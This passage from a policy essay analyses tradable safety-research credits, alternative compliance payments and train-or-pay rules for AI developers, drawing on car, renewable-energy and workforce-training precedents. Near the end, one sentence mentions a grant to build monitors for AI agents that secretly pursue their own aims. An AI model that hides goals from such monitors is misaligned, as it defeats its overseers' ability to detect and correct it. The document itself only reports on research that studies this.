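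In the three-developer example, A would sell 45 credits instead of 71 if it took its effect on the price into account. The price would rise from $1.71 million to $2.06 million, and A's profit from $26 million to $38 million. B would do slightly more than its own 100 units and sell the surplus. The total cost of 300 units would be $265 million, compared with $257 million in a competitive market and $350 million without trade. A's market power would therefore reduce the saving from trade by less than a tenth. If C had market power instead, it would buy 50 credits rather than 57, and the total cost would be about $1 million higher than in a competitive market.

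Following Hahn's exception, the regulator could remove the problem by setting A's floor at 171 units, B's at 86 and C's at 43. But it would have to know all three cost curves, and if it did, it could order the cheapest division of the work directly and wouldn't need a market.

A refusal to sell would do much more damage. If A did its 100 units and stayed out of the market, only B and C could trade. The price would rise to $2.67 million and the total cost to $317 million, so about two thirds of the saving would be lost. C would pay $43 million more. A would give up a profit of $26 million, but it competes with C for customers and for the lead in AI, so it might well think the harm to C was worth that loss.

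Competition law would restrain some of this behavior. In the United States, a company may generally choose whom it sells to, even when it dominates its market. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski operator in Aspen that had ended a joint lift ticket with a smaller rival, but in 2004 it described that case as near the outer limit of what the law forbids. European Union law can require a dominant company to supply a competitor, mainly when the competitor can't manage without the product. C would struggle to prove that, since it could do its own research or pay instead, if the law allowed it.

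Sellers A and B would run a serious risk of prosecution if they agreed on a credit price or agreed not to sell to C. Even honest negotiations could give rivals information that helps them coordinate on matters unrelated to safety. A's asking price reveals something about its costs, and a contract for next year's credits might reveal how much compute A expects to have.

An auction run by the regulator would help with both problems. Developers would submit sealed offers and the regulator would match sellers to buyers, so A could not single out C and would not need to talk to it. A could still offer fewer credits to everyone. Allowing universities and independent laboratories to sell credits would make that less effective, if they could get enough compute to do comparable work.

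The regulator would also have to avoid dividing credits into too many types. Montgomery describes the economist Kenneth Arrow's theoretical remedy for pollution, a separate market for every combination of harm, polluter and victim. Montgomery calls Arrow's conclusion pessimistic because each market would have only one buyer and one seller. Separate credits for interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, and for defenses against misuse might make trades fairer, but with five developers, each type might have only one seller.

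### What happened in the car industry

Carmakers provide some evidence that competitors will trade. Under earlier American policies, companies that missed clean-vehicle requirements could buy credits from competitors that had exceeded them (Michigan Public, 2026). Tesla, which makes only electric cars, sold credits to its rivals for years. Its credit sales were a record $2.76 billion in 2024 and $1.99 billion in 2025 (Electrek, *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q2 2026 financial results*, 2026). The 2025 sales equaled more than half of Tesla's net profit that year, which was $3.79 billion (electrive, *Double-digit revenue decline*, 2026).

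So a company will sell to direct competitors if the price is good, but Tesla had little reason to refuse. Its credits cost almost nothing to produce because it was building electric cars anyway, so the sales were nearly pure profit. No carmaker could expect to win the whole market by denying credits to a rival. An AI developer has more to gain from refusing if it believes the first company to build a much stronger model will dominate the industry.

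Tesla's income from credits has since fallen sharply. It earned $380 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $146 million in the second. In the third quarter, the latest available, it earned $113 million, 73 percent less than a year earlier (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). The total for the three quarters was $639 million, down from $1.45 billion in the same period of 2025.

Electrek attributes the fall in Tesla's credit income to a change in federal law that cut the penalties for missing fuel-economy standards to zero, which removed the main reason to buy credits. Fortune (2025) had already reported in October 2025 that the Trump administration's moves to unwind fuel-economy and emissions rules were cutting off that revenue.

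A safety credit would be just as exposed. In the three-developer example, A spends $97 million on 71 units beyond its own floor because it expects to sell them for $122 million. If Congress abolished the penalty for falling short, B and C would stop buying, and A would have researchers and chips assigned to work that no one was paying for. Tesla could keep building cars after losing its credit income because customers paid for the cars. Most of A's extra research would bring in no other income, so A would probably stop doing it. A developer that foresaw this risk might not build the extra capacity, or might charge more for its credits.

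### Would the seller spend the money on capability research?

The law didn't specify how Tesla should use its credit income, and much of the company's money now goes to AI. *Tesla's First Ever Annual Revenue Drop Is Not The Concerning Part* (CleanTechnica, January 2026) reported that Tesla was about to invest $2 billion, almost exactly what it had earned from credits in 2025, in xAI, one of the developers that signed the White House accord.

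The match is probably a coincidence, because Tesla's research spending grew fastest as its credit income disappeared. InsideEVs (2026) reports that research and development costs rose 49 percent to $2.37 billion in the second quarter as the company invested in AI, driverless taxis and robots. They reached $2.76 billion in the third quarter, 69 percent more than a year earlier. Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026) lists spending on AI and research, along with lower credit revenue, among the causes of a 56 percent drop in operating profit. Tesla still held $45 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could spend what it wanted on AI with or without credits.

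A leading AI developer that can raise billions from investors may be in the same position. Extra income matters more to a company that is short of cash, and its effect also depends on how much of it is profit. A receives $122 million for its credits but spends $97 million of it on the additional research, leaving $26 million for other purposes. If A had sold credits for research it was going to do anyway, as Tesla in effect did with its cars, the whole $122 million would be free for capability research.

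Buyers also end up with more money. C saves $65 million by trading, two and a half times A's profit, and B saves $2 million. All of the $93 million that trading saves could go to capability research, and most of it would belong to C, which bought credits in place of more than half of its own safety work.

Two summaries of modeling work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu suggest when this would be dangerous. In the model behind *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, developers divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps them win. Unrestricted support for one developer can reduce total safety, because its competitors may take more risks to keep up. A modest subsidy generally does less harm, or more good, when it goes to the leading developer, because helping one that is behind makes the race closer. An enormous subsidy can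 increase safety by putting one developer too far ahead to catch, but credit income on the scale of this example would be far too small to do that.

By that reasoning, the effect of trading depends on why C's costs are high. If C is a weaker developer with a small safety team, its $65 million brings it closer to its rivals and may push all of them to take more risks. If C is the leader and its costs are high because it needs its chips to serve customers, the money extends its lead and may reduce the pressure to take risks. This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, so it would be a weak basis for deciding who may trade.

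*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* compares unrestricted support for developers with three alternatives: money reserved for safety research, subsidies for developers that reach a certified level of safety, and penalties for those that don't. All three work better than unrestricted support, and the subsidies and penalties can be considerably more effective than the reserved money. The credit example shows one reason for caution about reserved money. If the regulator ordered A to spend its $26 million profit on safety, A could cut $26 million from safety work it had already planned and move that to capability research.

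Raising the floor is harder to evade. If the floor were about 117 units per developer, the three developers would again spend $350 million in total, so trading would no longer free any money for the industry as a whole. Compared with a 100-unit floor without trade, A and C would each still have $17 million more, and B would have $33 million less.

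## What happens when paying is cheaper than complying?

With credits alone, the three developers in the earlier example do all 300 required units of safety research, at a credit price of about $1.71 million. Now suppose lawmakers also let a developer pay $1 million for each missing unit. A does 100 units, because its hundredth unit costs exactly $1 million. B stops at 50 and C at 25, because any further unit would cost them more than the payment. Together they do 175 units instead of 300, and the shared fund receives $125 million, with $50 million from B and $75 million from C.

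Credit trading stops because A would want more than $1 million for a 101st unit, and B and C won't offer that much when they can pay the fund instead. A loses its income from credits, so its bill rises from $24 million to $50 million. B's bill falls from $98 million to $75 million and C's from $135 million to about $88 million, so C, which has the largest shortfall, gains the most from the option to pay.

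The amount of research depends heavily on the size of the payment:

| Payment per missing unit | Units done | Units missing | Paid into the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6m | 105 | 195 | $117m |
| $1.0m | 175 | 125 | $125m |
| $1.4m | 245 | 55 | $77m |
| $1.8m | 300 | 0 | $0 |

A payment above $1.71 million doesn't change the credit market, but a lower one replaces some research with money. The fund might pay for some of the missing research, but not by hiring the same three developers, who would need about $170 million to do the 125 missing units even if they made no profit.

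### Renewable certificates and their price ceiling

American electricity suppliers have had this choice for more than two decades. Barbose (2026), in *U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards*, counts 27 states, plus the District of Columbia, with a renewable portfolio standard, the kind of rule Rhode Island has. A wind farm can sell its certificates separately from its electricity, and a supplier complies by retiring them, or using them up. Many states accept a payment for each missing certificate, while others may waive the shortfall, defer it or impose a penalty.

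Where certificates are scarce, their price rises almost to the level of the payment. In New England it has stayed near $40 per megawatt-hour, just below the payments in Massachusetts and Connecticut. The District of Columbia is an extreme case because its solar certificates must come mostly from panels in the city, where there is little room for them. The District set its solar payment at $500 per megawatt-hour through 2023, and Barbose finds that certificate prices there are still high, though below the payment.

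If the supply of credits grows enough, their price falls well below the payment that caps it. Solar certificates in Maryland cost an average of $345 in 2008, when the payment was $450, according to the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Renewable Energy Portfolio Standard* (2025). By 2018 the average had fallen to $32. Maryland had also lowered the payment to $175, but that was still more than five times the price of a certificate, so the drop came mainly from new supply.

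Even with the option to pay, states have generally met their recent targets, at an average cost of about 5 percent of customers' electricity bills. Barbose names four states with notable shortfalls in their main targets. New York and Illinois have contracts for many projects that developers are still building. Barbose attributes the large shortfalls in Delaware and Maryland to payments that are low compared with those in nearby states.

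Who bears the payment can matter as much as its size. Pennsylvania lets utilities recover the cost of certificates from their customers, but not the payment. A Pennsylvania utility would therefore rather buy a $50 certificate, which its customers pay for, than make a $45 payment, which comes out of its own profit. Rhode Island lets utilities recover prudent payments, so shareholders there have much less reason to care which option the utility chooses. Pennsylvania isn't among the four states with notable shortfalls, but its general payment of $45 is also well above Maryland's, so we can't tell from its record how much the recovery rule contributes.

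Lawmakers couldn't copy that rule for AI developers, because no regulator sets the prices of AI services. They could achieve part of the effect by not letting companies deduct the payment from taxable profit. At the US corporate tax rate of 21 percent, $1.27 million of research costs a profitable company $1 million after the deduction. A nondeductible payment of $1 million would therefore match a deductible one of $1.27 million, and the three developers would do about 220 units instead of 175. Denying the deduction would make little immediate difference to a developer that is losing money and owes no tax.

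### How Maryland's payment became the cheaper option

Maryland lowered the payment that electricity suppliers can make instead of meeting its renewable power requirement, while raising the requirement itself. For the main category of renewable power, which excludes solar, the state code published by FindLaw sets the payment at $40 per megawatt-hour through 2016, $30 from 2019 to 2023 and $27.50 in 2024, with further cuts to $22.35 in 2030. The share of electricity that suppliers must cover with certificates of all kinds rose from 23.2 percent in 2019 to 36.2 percent in 2024, and will reach 52.5 percent in 2030.

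Certificates in the main category cost suppliers an average of $7.77 in 2019 and $27.09 in 2024, when the average was only 41 cents below the payment. That average understates the market price because it covers only the certificates that suppliers chose to use in Maryland. On June 21, 2023, certificates for that year were worth $32.95 each, while the payment was $30, according to the Maryland Energy Administration's *Strategic Energy Investment Fund* (2026). The agency says the low payment was meant to relieve pressure in the regional market and keep certificates near or below $30, but paying became the cheapest way to comply.

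For 2024, suppliers covered 36 percent of their obligation with certificates and the rest with payments. The payments totaled a record $365 million ($362 million in another of the commission's tables), up from about $52,000 in 2020. Between 2022 and 2024, the total cost of compliance rose 41 percent, from $439 million to $617 million, while the number of certificates that suppliers retired fell by more than half, from 16.2 million to 7 million.

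The commission gives two possible causes, a general shortage and higher payments in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The second seems to have been important. Of the Maryland wind certificates that suppliers in any state retired to meet 2024 requirements, 60 percent counted toward New Jersey's standard and only 13 percent toward Maryland's. Solar certificates had few other buyers, so 99 percent of those from Maryland systems counted toward Maryland's standard. Suppliers met about 80 percent of Maryland's solar requirement but only 22 percent of its main one, even though the average certificate in both categories cost slightly less than the payment.

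Safety credits could move in the same way. If California charged $1 million per missing unit, the European Union charged $3 million, and both accepted the same credits, developers would sell their credits to companies that had to comply in Europe. California would collect payments even if total research was adequate. Governments that accept each other's credits would therefore need to set similar payments.

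The loss of renewable power was probably smaller than Maryland's 64 percent shortfall suggests. A wind farm that sells its certificate in New Jersey still generates the electricity. Inside Climate News' *Maryland's Renewable Energy Program* also describes an advocacy group's analysis, which found that two thirds of the certificates used in 2023 came from facilities built before 2008. Maryland's payments may therefore have replaced many certificates that did little to get new plants built. The payments could still have helped get new plants built if the state had spent the money on them.

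### What Maryland did with the money

The payments go into the state's Strategic Energy Investment Fund. Until 2025, the law generally allowed the state to spend them only on loans and grants for new renewable sources that poorer, overburdened or underserved communities owned or directly benefited from. The money came in faster than officials spent it, and the balance reached $418.4 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026). The Maryland Energy Administration complained that a narrow official reading of "directly benefit" severely limited what it could spend.

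Lawmakers responded by widening the permitted uses of the payments. The Maryland General Assembly's *Next Generation Energy Act*, passed in 2025, allowed the state to refund them to households through their electricity bills, once in a summer month and once in a winter month. The refunds make some sense because customers bear much of the cost of compliance through those bills, but refunded money doesn't buy any renewable power.

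In January 2026 Maryland had a budget gap to close, and the governor proposed moving $259 million of the payments into the state's General Fund, which pays for ordinary government spending. The General Assembly's analysts estimated that the governor's whole plan would leave $0.2 million in the account by the end of fiscal 2027. The Senate Budget and Taxation Committee's *SEIF Additional Pages* (2026) kept the $259 million transfer and divided another $312 million among new purposes:

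| Use in the Senate plan, March 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| General Fund | $259m |
| Costs of a household energy-efficiency program | $100m |
| Auction of grants for new renewable power and storage | $100m |
| University research in any field | $42m |
| Discounts for low-income customers | $36.8m |
| Solar panels on state buildings | $20m |
| Heating and cooling in schools, storage grants and permit reviews | $13.2m |

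Another $98 million was to stay with the Energy Administration, mostly for solar programs. Even if all of it led to new clean energy, only about a third of the total would have gone to the purpose Maryland created the payment for.

The final budget followed at least part of this plan. When the governor signed it, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram (2026) reported that it included $100 million for the efficiency program, whose costs customers otherwise cover through a surcharge. A 2026 law from the Maryland General Assembly also requires auctions that use the compliance money. Inside Climate News' *Maryland Passes Energy Bill That Delivers Short-Term Relief* (2026) reports that the state took more than $700 million from the whole investment fund, which also holds carbon permit revenue, partly to close a $1.5 billion budget gap. The state had used the fund this way the year before too, and environmental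 groups failed to get a law passed to prohibit it.

A state that relies on the payments has a reason to keep them too low. Maryland's budget department expects $336.9 million from them in each of fiscal 2026 and 2027, and the state would lose that money if suppliers started buying certificates again. In the three-developer example, the fund would collect the most, about $129 million, if the payment were set at roughly $0.86 million, but developers would then do only half of the required research. Reserving the money for safety research by law would weaken this incentive, but Maryland had a similar restriction for renewable power, and its lawmakers changed it once the balance was large.

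### Returning the money to companies that comply

Britain's Renewables Obligation, which began in 2002, requires electricity suppliers either to hand in certificates or to pay a fixed buy-out price for each one they lack. The energy regulator then returns the buy-out money to suppliers in proportion to the certificates they handed in. Each certificate therefore saves a supplier the buy-out price and earns it a share of what other suppliers paid.

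If b is the buy-out price and f is the fraction of the obligation that suppliers meet with certificates, each certificate is worth

b + b(1 − f)/f = b/f

A certificate could be worth more than the buy-out price, which suppliers paid for each certificate they were short, because the regulator returned that money to suppliers that had certificates. In the year to March 2004, the buy-out price was £30.51 and the regulator returned about £23 per certificate, so each was worth roughly £53. If suppliers met only half of the obligation, a certificate would be worth twice the buy-out price.

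Under this rule, a payment of $1 million per missing unit would get more research from the three developers. They would do about 229 units instead of 175, provided that each treats the refund per unit as fixed. The 71 missing units would bring in $71 million, enough to refund $0.31 million for each unit done. By doing another unit, a developer would avoid the $1 million payment and receive the $0.31 million refund, so all three would continue until their marginal cost reached $1.31 million.

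The extra reward disappears as the industry approaches full compliance. If suppliers hold more certificates than they need, the price can drop sharply. Since 2009 the British government has guarded against this by setting the obligation above the number of certificates it expects, usually by about 10 percent. In safety research, a few large developers would also take into account their own effect on the refund. A would receive more money whenever C did less research, and might hold back some of its own units to keep the refunds high.

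Returning all the money also leaves nothing for researchers outside the companies. A government could return half instead. In the example, developers would then do about 212 units and the fund would keep $44 million. That seems a reasonable compromise if outside researchers can do work that developers can't, and it would leave lawmakers with less money to divert than if the government returned nothing.

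### A fuel-economy penalty that carmakers treated as a price

A fine can work like an alternative compliance payment if it is small enough. For decades, the United States fined carmakers $5.50 per car for every tenth of a mile per gallon by which their fleets missed the fuel-economy standard. A company that missed by two miles per gallon owed $110 for each car in its fleet. For a luxury carmaker, that was much cheaper than redesigning its engines or selling smaller cars, and several European brands paid year after year.

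Inflation made paying easier. The penalty was $5 when the standards began with 1978 models. By 2018 it would have had to be about $19 to have the same value, but it was still $5.50. The government raised it to $14 for 2019 models after a long legal fight. By then some of the largest carmakers were paying too. General Motors paid $128 million for its 2016 and 2017 models, and Stellantis, which owns Chrysler and Jeep, paid $236 million for 2018 and 2019.

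In July 2025 Congress set the penalty for missing fuel-economy standards to zero, which cut into Tesla's credit sales, and the government applied the change to car models going back to 2022. The standards remained law, but carmakers no longer paid anything for missing them. A safety floor would have the same weakness if its only enforcement were a payment that lawmakers could remove in a budget bill. A duty to do a minimum amount of research, with no option to pay instead, would still bind developers after such a change.

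### Setting a payment while AI budgets multiply

An AI payment would need adjusting more often than any of these. Rhode Island's inflation index raised its payment by 17 percent in nine years, while in Gan's scenario developers' compute quadruples in one year.

How the law expresses the payment determines what the regulator should adjust. Suppose a developer runs one million chips all year and each chip rents for $3 an hour. One percent of its compute is then worth about $263 million. A payment of $400 million for each missing percentage point would be about one and a half times that, so the developer would do the research. But if the developer grew to three million chips while the floor and the payment stayed the same, a percentage point would be worth $788 million, and paying would cost about half as much as complying.

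A payment per missing chip-hour avoids that problem. At $4.50 per chip-hour, the developer's bill for a missing percentage point would triple if its number of chips tripled. The payment would still become too low if strong demand pushed the rent from $3 to $6, so the law should set the payment as a multiple of the current rent and have the regulator update it every few months. If rents fell, the payment would fall too, but it would not become cheaper than the research.

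The regulator could also tie the payment to the price of credits. Pennsylvania does this for solar power, setting the payment at twice the average price of a solar certificate, plus an adjustment for rebates. If the regulator used last year's price of $1.71 million, the payment would be $3.43 million, and the three developers would do all 300 units as long as costs stayed the same. If the cost of every unit tripled during the year, they would do only 200. Five developers might also trade too few credits to give the regulator a reliable price. Chip rents come from a much larger market, so they are the better index for a floor measured in compute.

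The right multiple is harder to choose. Rent measures what another customer would pay for a chip, but a developer that expects a few months' lead to decide the race may value its own chips far more. If it values a chip-hour at $10 and can't easily rent more chips, it will pay one and a half times a $3 rent, or $4.50, rather than give up the hour. The regulator can't observe that value, but it can see how many developers pay instead of complying. If several of them pay for a large part of their obligation, the multiple is too low, and the regulator should be able to raise it within months, without a new law.

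## Do firms that must train or pay train more?

Several governments have required employers to spend a minimum share of their payroll on training workers or pay the difference. Like a safety floor, such a rule requires effort regardless of what the effort achieves. It differs from Maryland's electricity rule because paying is never cheaper than complying. Suppose a company must spend $100,000 and has spent $60,000. It can put another $40,000 into training or give the government $40,000. Even if the extra training is worth only $5,000 to the company, it is the better choice unless the paperwork costs more than $5,000.

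Nearly every company should therefore report enough training, and most do. It is much harder to tell whether workers receive more training than they would without the rule.

### The rules in Quebec, France and Australia

Quebec's 1% law dates from 1995. It now applies to employers with payrolls above C$2 million, who pay any shortfall in training spending into a workforce skills fund, according to Revenu Québec's *Contribution to the Workforce Skills Development and Recognition Fund*. *The French Mandate to Spend on Training* (Bishop, 1993) describes an older French rule, which Parliament enacted in 1971. Australia introduced its Training Guarantee in 1990, suspended it in 1994 and abolished it in 1996, according to *Mechanisms for increasing employer contributions to training* (Smith and Billett, 2004).

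| | Quebec | France | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Payroll above C$250,000 from 1998, C$1m from 2004, C$2m today | 10 or more employees | Payroll above A$200,000 |
| Minimum share of payroll | 1% | 0.8% at first, 1.4% by 1993 | 1.5% |
| What counts | Structured training in job-related skills that other employers can use | Mainly courses with a curriculum, held away from the worker's usual post; also payments into training funds and programs for unemployed youth | "Structured" training |
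| Who receives the shortfall | A skills fund | The state, as a tax | The tax office |

All three rules favored formal courses, which are easier to document than advice from a colleague. In Quebec, 1,169 firms, roughly one in nine of those covered, fell short in 2004 and paid C$14.6 million, or about C$12,500 each.

### More courses in Quebec, but perhaps not more training

The best test of Quebec's law comes from its partial repeal in January 2004, when the province exempted firms with payrolls between C$250,000 and C$1 million. *Do Train-or-Pay Schemes Really Increase Training Levels?* (Dostie 2012) uses a national survey of workplaces to compare these firms with smaller ones, which the law had never covered, and larger ones, which it still covered.

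The share of employees who took classroom training at medium-sized workplaces fell from 34.7 percent in 2003 to 23.1 percent in 2005. The share who received on-the-job training, usually informal instruction from a colleague or supervisor, rose from 36.7 to 43.7 percent. After subtracting the changes at similar workplaces in neighboring Ontario, where the law had not changed, Dostie estimates that the repeal reduced classroom training by 7.1 percentage points and increased on-the-job training by 10.9. Dostie concludes that the law had led employers to replace informal training with courses and had not raised the total amount of training.

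The evidence for that conclusion is fairly thin. The margin of error on the 10.9 points runs from almost zero to about 21. On-the-job training at medium-sized workplaces had also jumped by nearly 10 points between 2001 and 2003, before the repeal took effect, though employers may have begun to adjust when the government announced the plan in June 2003. The survey counts people, not hours, so ten minutes with a supervisor counts as much as a week-long course. If courses were longer under the law, it could have raised total training even though the number of people trained stayed the same.

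Later evidence is more favorable to the law. Quebec raised the payroll threshold to C$2 million in 2015, and a government evaluation found that employers with payrolls between C$1 million and C$2 million have trained significantly less since then. Ordre CRHA's *Avis en faveur d’une réforme de la Loi favorisant le développement* (2025), a brief from the province's professional body for human resources advisers, cites that result and an average compliance rate of 90 percent. The research center CIRANO's *Étude rétrospective et prospective de la loi favorisant le développement* (2026) also credits the law with making companies substantially more likely to train their workers. But it does not judge whether the law is effective, because there is no good data on the mix of training that companies use or on the quality of the courses. It seems safe to say that the law produced more formal training,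 but nobody knows how much of it replaced other kinds of training.

### New training or new bookkeeping?

French employers spent 1.35 percent of payroll on formal training in 1972 and 3.14 percent in 1990. The required share rose by only 0.4 points over that period, so the minimum can't directly explain most of the increase. The rule gave firms that regularly spent more than the minimum no reason to add training, and according to Bishop, those firms employed two thirds of the workers covered.

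Another 27 percent worked at firms that reported exactly the required 1.2 percent in 1990. Some of these firms had probably raised their spending to reach the minimum. But French officials told Bishop that many smaller companies stopped recording their training once they had enough to comply. Bishop could not tell how much of the response was real and how much was creative accounting. France employed 120 controllers to check the reports of every employer in the country.

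Australia's Training Guarantee may also have raised spending on training without adding much training time. Private employers' spending rose from 1.7 percent of payroll in 1989 to 2.6 percent in 1993, while public employers, already well above the minimum, stayed at about 3.3 percent, as we would expect if the Guarantee made low spenders spend more. But in the surveys that Smith and Billett compile, average training time per employee rose only from 5.5 to 5.6 hours a quarter, while spending per employee rose from A$133 to A$191. Each hour therefore cost about 40 percent more, and inflation explains only part of that increase. Employers may have bought better courses, paid higher prices, or started to count costs they had previously left out.

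Evidence from workers is mixed. In a separate household survey, the share who had attended an in-house course fell from 34.9 percent in 1989 to 31.3 percent in 1993, but more of them reported on-the-job training and outside courses. Smith and Billett report general agreement that the scheme failed to raise training for most employees in any significant or lasting way. They also cite researchers who blame the scheme's abolition for a fall in total training spending from 2.9 percent of payroll in 1993 to 2.5 percent in 1996. Both views can be right if the scheme affected only a minority of employers, who cut back once it ended.

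### Why governments exempted smaller firms

The Australian Bureau of Statistics found that the share of employers providing structured training fell from 22.6 percent in 1993 to 17.8 percent in 1996. The drop was sharpest among small employers, those with fewer than 100 employees. Employers that still provided training spent more per employee than before.

Small firms were also the most likely to pay instead of train. In Quebec between 2000 and 2003, about 87 percent of firms with payrolls above C$1 million met the requirement, compared with about 69 percent of those with payrolls between C$250,000 and C$500,000. A firm with a payroll of C$300,000 owed C$3,000 in training or payment. If documenting its courses cost C$2,000 in staff time and the training was worth C$1,500 to the firm, paying was cheaper. A firm a hundred times larger could spread similar paperwork over C$300,000 of training.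 Pangarkar's *Approaching its 15th anniversary, 'one-per-cent training law' seen as one more tax* reports that many small employers paid to avoid the record-keeping and regarded the law as another tax. Much of the training they did was informal, so it didn't count.

Quebec's government gave this burden as its reason for the 2004 exemption, which cut the number of firms covered from 37,346 to 10,832 but left most private-sector employees under the law. When the government later raised the threshold, the union federations CSD, CSN, CSQ and FTQ (2016) complained in a joint brief that it had announced the increase in a budget speech, outside the partnership with unions and employers on which training policy was supposed to be based.

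Australia made its rule more flexible only months before suspending the whole scheme. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Training Guarantee (Administration) Amendment Act 1994* let employers carry surplus training forward, postpone a shortfall, and gain an exemption as "outstanding trainers". Smith and Billett conclude that general national levies tend to produce resentment and superficial compliance, and that employers accept a levy more readily when their own industry has identified the need for it. France has also moved away from train-or-pay, and Cedefop's *Financing adult learning* (2020) dates the latest major reform of the French levy to 2018.

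Paperwork would be a weaker objection to a safety floor, which would cover only a few very large developers. A more serious concern is that France's rule did not increase training at large firms. Those with over 2,000 employees spent 4.99 percent of payroll on training, about four times the minimum. A safety floor that every covered developer already exceeded would not increase spending either, although it could still stop them from cutting back later.

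### The British version, in which every large employer pays first

Since 2017 the United Kingdom has collected the money in advance. Education Hub's *How are apprenticeships funded and what is the apprenticeship levy* (2023) explains that employers with annual pay bills above £3 million pay a 0.5 percent levy into an online account, which they can spend on apprenticeship training. The first £3 million is exempt, so an employer with a pay bill of £103 million pays £500,000 a year. It gets that money back only by training apprentices, and whatever it doesn't use helps pay for apprentices at smaller firms.

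Large employers soon found that they could call existing employees apprentices. *Levy paying employer decisions and accounting for prior learning*, research for the government, found that employers often saw training existing staff as an easier way to spend the levy than recruiting, especially if their boards were pressing them to use it up. Dickinson and Hogarth found that some converted existing training programs into apprenticeships. EDSK's *Runaway training* reports that 46 percent of apprentices had worked for their employer for at least six months before starting their apprenticeship. In 2023–24, £430 million was spent on apprentices who already had a degree-level qualification, according to the Fabian Society's *Levying Up* (2025). That is about a sixth of England's apprenticeship spending that year.

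Meanwhile, the number of apprentices has fallen 34 percent since 2015–16, and 40 percent among those under 19, according to the Learning and Work Institute's *Flex and match* (2025). The levy is probably not the only cause, since the government changed other apprenticeship rules at about the same time. The consultancy London Economics compared employers that paid the levy with similar ones that didn't, and found that the payers had cut lower-level apprenticeships less and increased higher-level ones more. Other training changed about equally in both groups. If levy payers had merely relabelled existing courses as apprenticeships, their other training should have fallen further. So some of the apprenticeships were probably new, though they went to more senior people than lawmakers intended.

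England spends nearly all of its apprenticeship budget, but the budget is smaller than the levy. Employers paid £4.1 billion in 2024–25, while England's apprenticeship budget was £2.8 billion. About £500 million a year goes to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For 2025–26, FE Week's *Apprenticeship budget top up piles cost pressure on ministers* estimates that the Treasury kept £780 million. Employers' accounts show about £6.5 billion unspent, but a minister told Parliament in February 2026 that this far exceeds the annual apprenticeship budget and has misled people about how much is available (Parallel Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026)). The balances record what employers may claim, and the Treasury decides separately how much to spend.

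*Growth and Skills Levy* (2026), a government factsheet, sets out tighter rules. Since August 2026, new money in an account expires after 12 months instead of 24. An employer that has used up its account must pay 25 percent of the training cost for new apprentices aged 25 or over, up from 5 percent. In September the government stopped funding new starts on 16 of more than 700 types of apprenticeship, including team leader, operations manager and chartered manager, because employers were using some types mainly to develop established staff. The levy now also covers short courses, including three in AI leadership. The faster expiry may work against the other changes, since employers with less time to spend the money have more reason to choose whatever training is easiest to arrange.

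### The definition can matter more than the percentage

Suppose an AI developer has one million chips. It uses 40,000 for safety research and another 30,000 to check that its products give customers accurate answers. If only the safety research counts, a 5 percent requirement makes the developer move another 10,000 chips to safety research. If the accuracy checks count too, the developer already meets a 7 percent requirement and doesn't have to add any. Lawmakers who raised the requirement from 5 to 7 percent but accepted the wider definition would get less new safety research from this developer.

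Under a narrow definition that counted only the work of a separate safety team, a developer could move engineers into that team from product groups where they had been finding and fixing dangerous behavior. Reported research would rise without any increase in total effort, much as Dostie believes happened with training in Quebec. Distinguishing safety research from capability research would be even harder.

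The choice of unit can limit some of this. Ordre CRHA wants Quebec to count hours of training instead of dollars, and the Australian figures support this, since spending rose while hours hardly changed. For AI, chip-hours would be harder to inflate than a budget, though an auditor would still have to check what the chips were used for. Approving types of work in advance isn't enough, because the British government had approved every apprenticeship it later stopped funding. An auditor should also compare each developer's current safety work with what it did under other names before the floor took effect.

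Training differs from safety research in that much of its benefit goes to the company that pays for it. French firms that spent four times the minimum presumably did so because skilled workers were worth the money. Developers have less to gain from safety research that mainly protects other people, so less of the research they did to meet a minimum might be work they would have done anyway. They would also have more to gain than employers from relabelling other work, such as product testing, as safety research, because they may lose nothing they value by skipping the real research, whereas an employer that fakes a course misses out on a better-trained worker.

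The difference also weakens Bishop's proposed remedy for the French rule, a 1 percent payroll tax that would fall by 20 cents for each dollar a company spent on training. A company would owe some tax until it spent 5 percent of payroll on training, so even companies already spending 4 percent would have a reason to do more. But they would still bear 80 cents of every dollar. Like the 25 percent tax credit proposed for AI companies, the reduction would be too small to make a developer start projects that mainly benefit others. Under the French rule, a developer below the minimum would have to spend the same amount on either research or the tax, so it would do the research.

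## Could a shared fund turn the money into useful research?

When a developer pays for a missing unit of safety research, the public loses nothing if the payment leads to at least as much safety as the unit would have. In the three-developer example, a payment of $1 million per missing unit gives the shared fund $125 million in place of 125 units. The fund can replace all of the missing research if equivalent research costs $1 million a unit. If it costs $2 million a unit, the fund can buy only 62.5 units, half of what was missing.

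Administration and quality change the break-even price. Suppose the payment is p, the fund spends a fraction h of its income on running itself, and each unit it buys is worth v times as much as a developer's own. The most it can afford to pay per unit is then

p × v × (1 − h)

If the payment is $1 million, overheads take 10 percent and outside research is worth 80 percent as much (v = 0.8), the limit is $720,000. But if the fund buys something that every developer can use, v could be 2, which would raise the limit to $1.8 million.

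The test is fairly demanding, because developers pay only when the research would cost them more than the payment. The 125 missing units would cost the three developers an average of $1.36 million per unit. To break even, the fund has to find people who can do equivalent work for about a quarter less. Some university groups probably can, because they pay much lower salaries.

### The funds that already exist

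AI companies already finance a small shared fund, the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the industry association Frontier Model Forum (FMF), set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropists and a little over $10 million. The FMF's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, out of over 100 applicants. One is building monitors for AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and several are testing whether models could help people carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks. The FMF's *Latest from the FMF* reports that grantees have completed tests of what models know about dangerous viruses and bacteria. Any developer can run such tests on its own models, so v could be above 1 for this kind of research.

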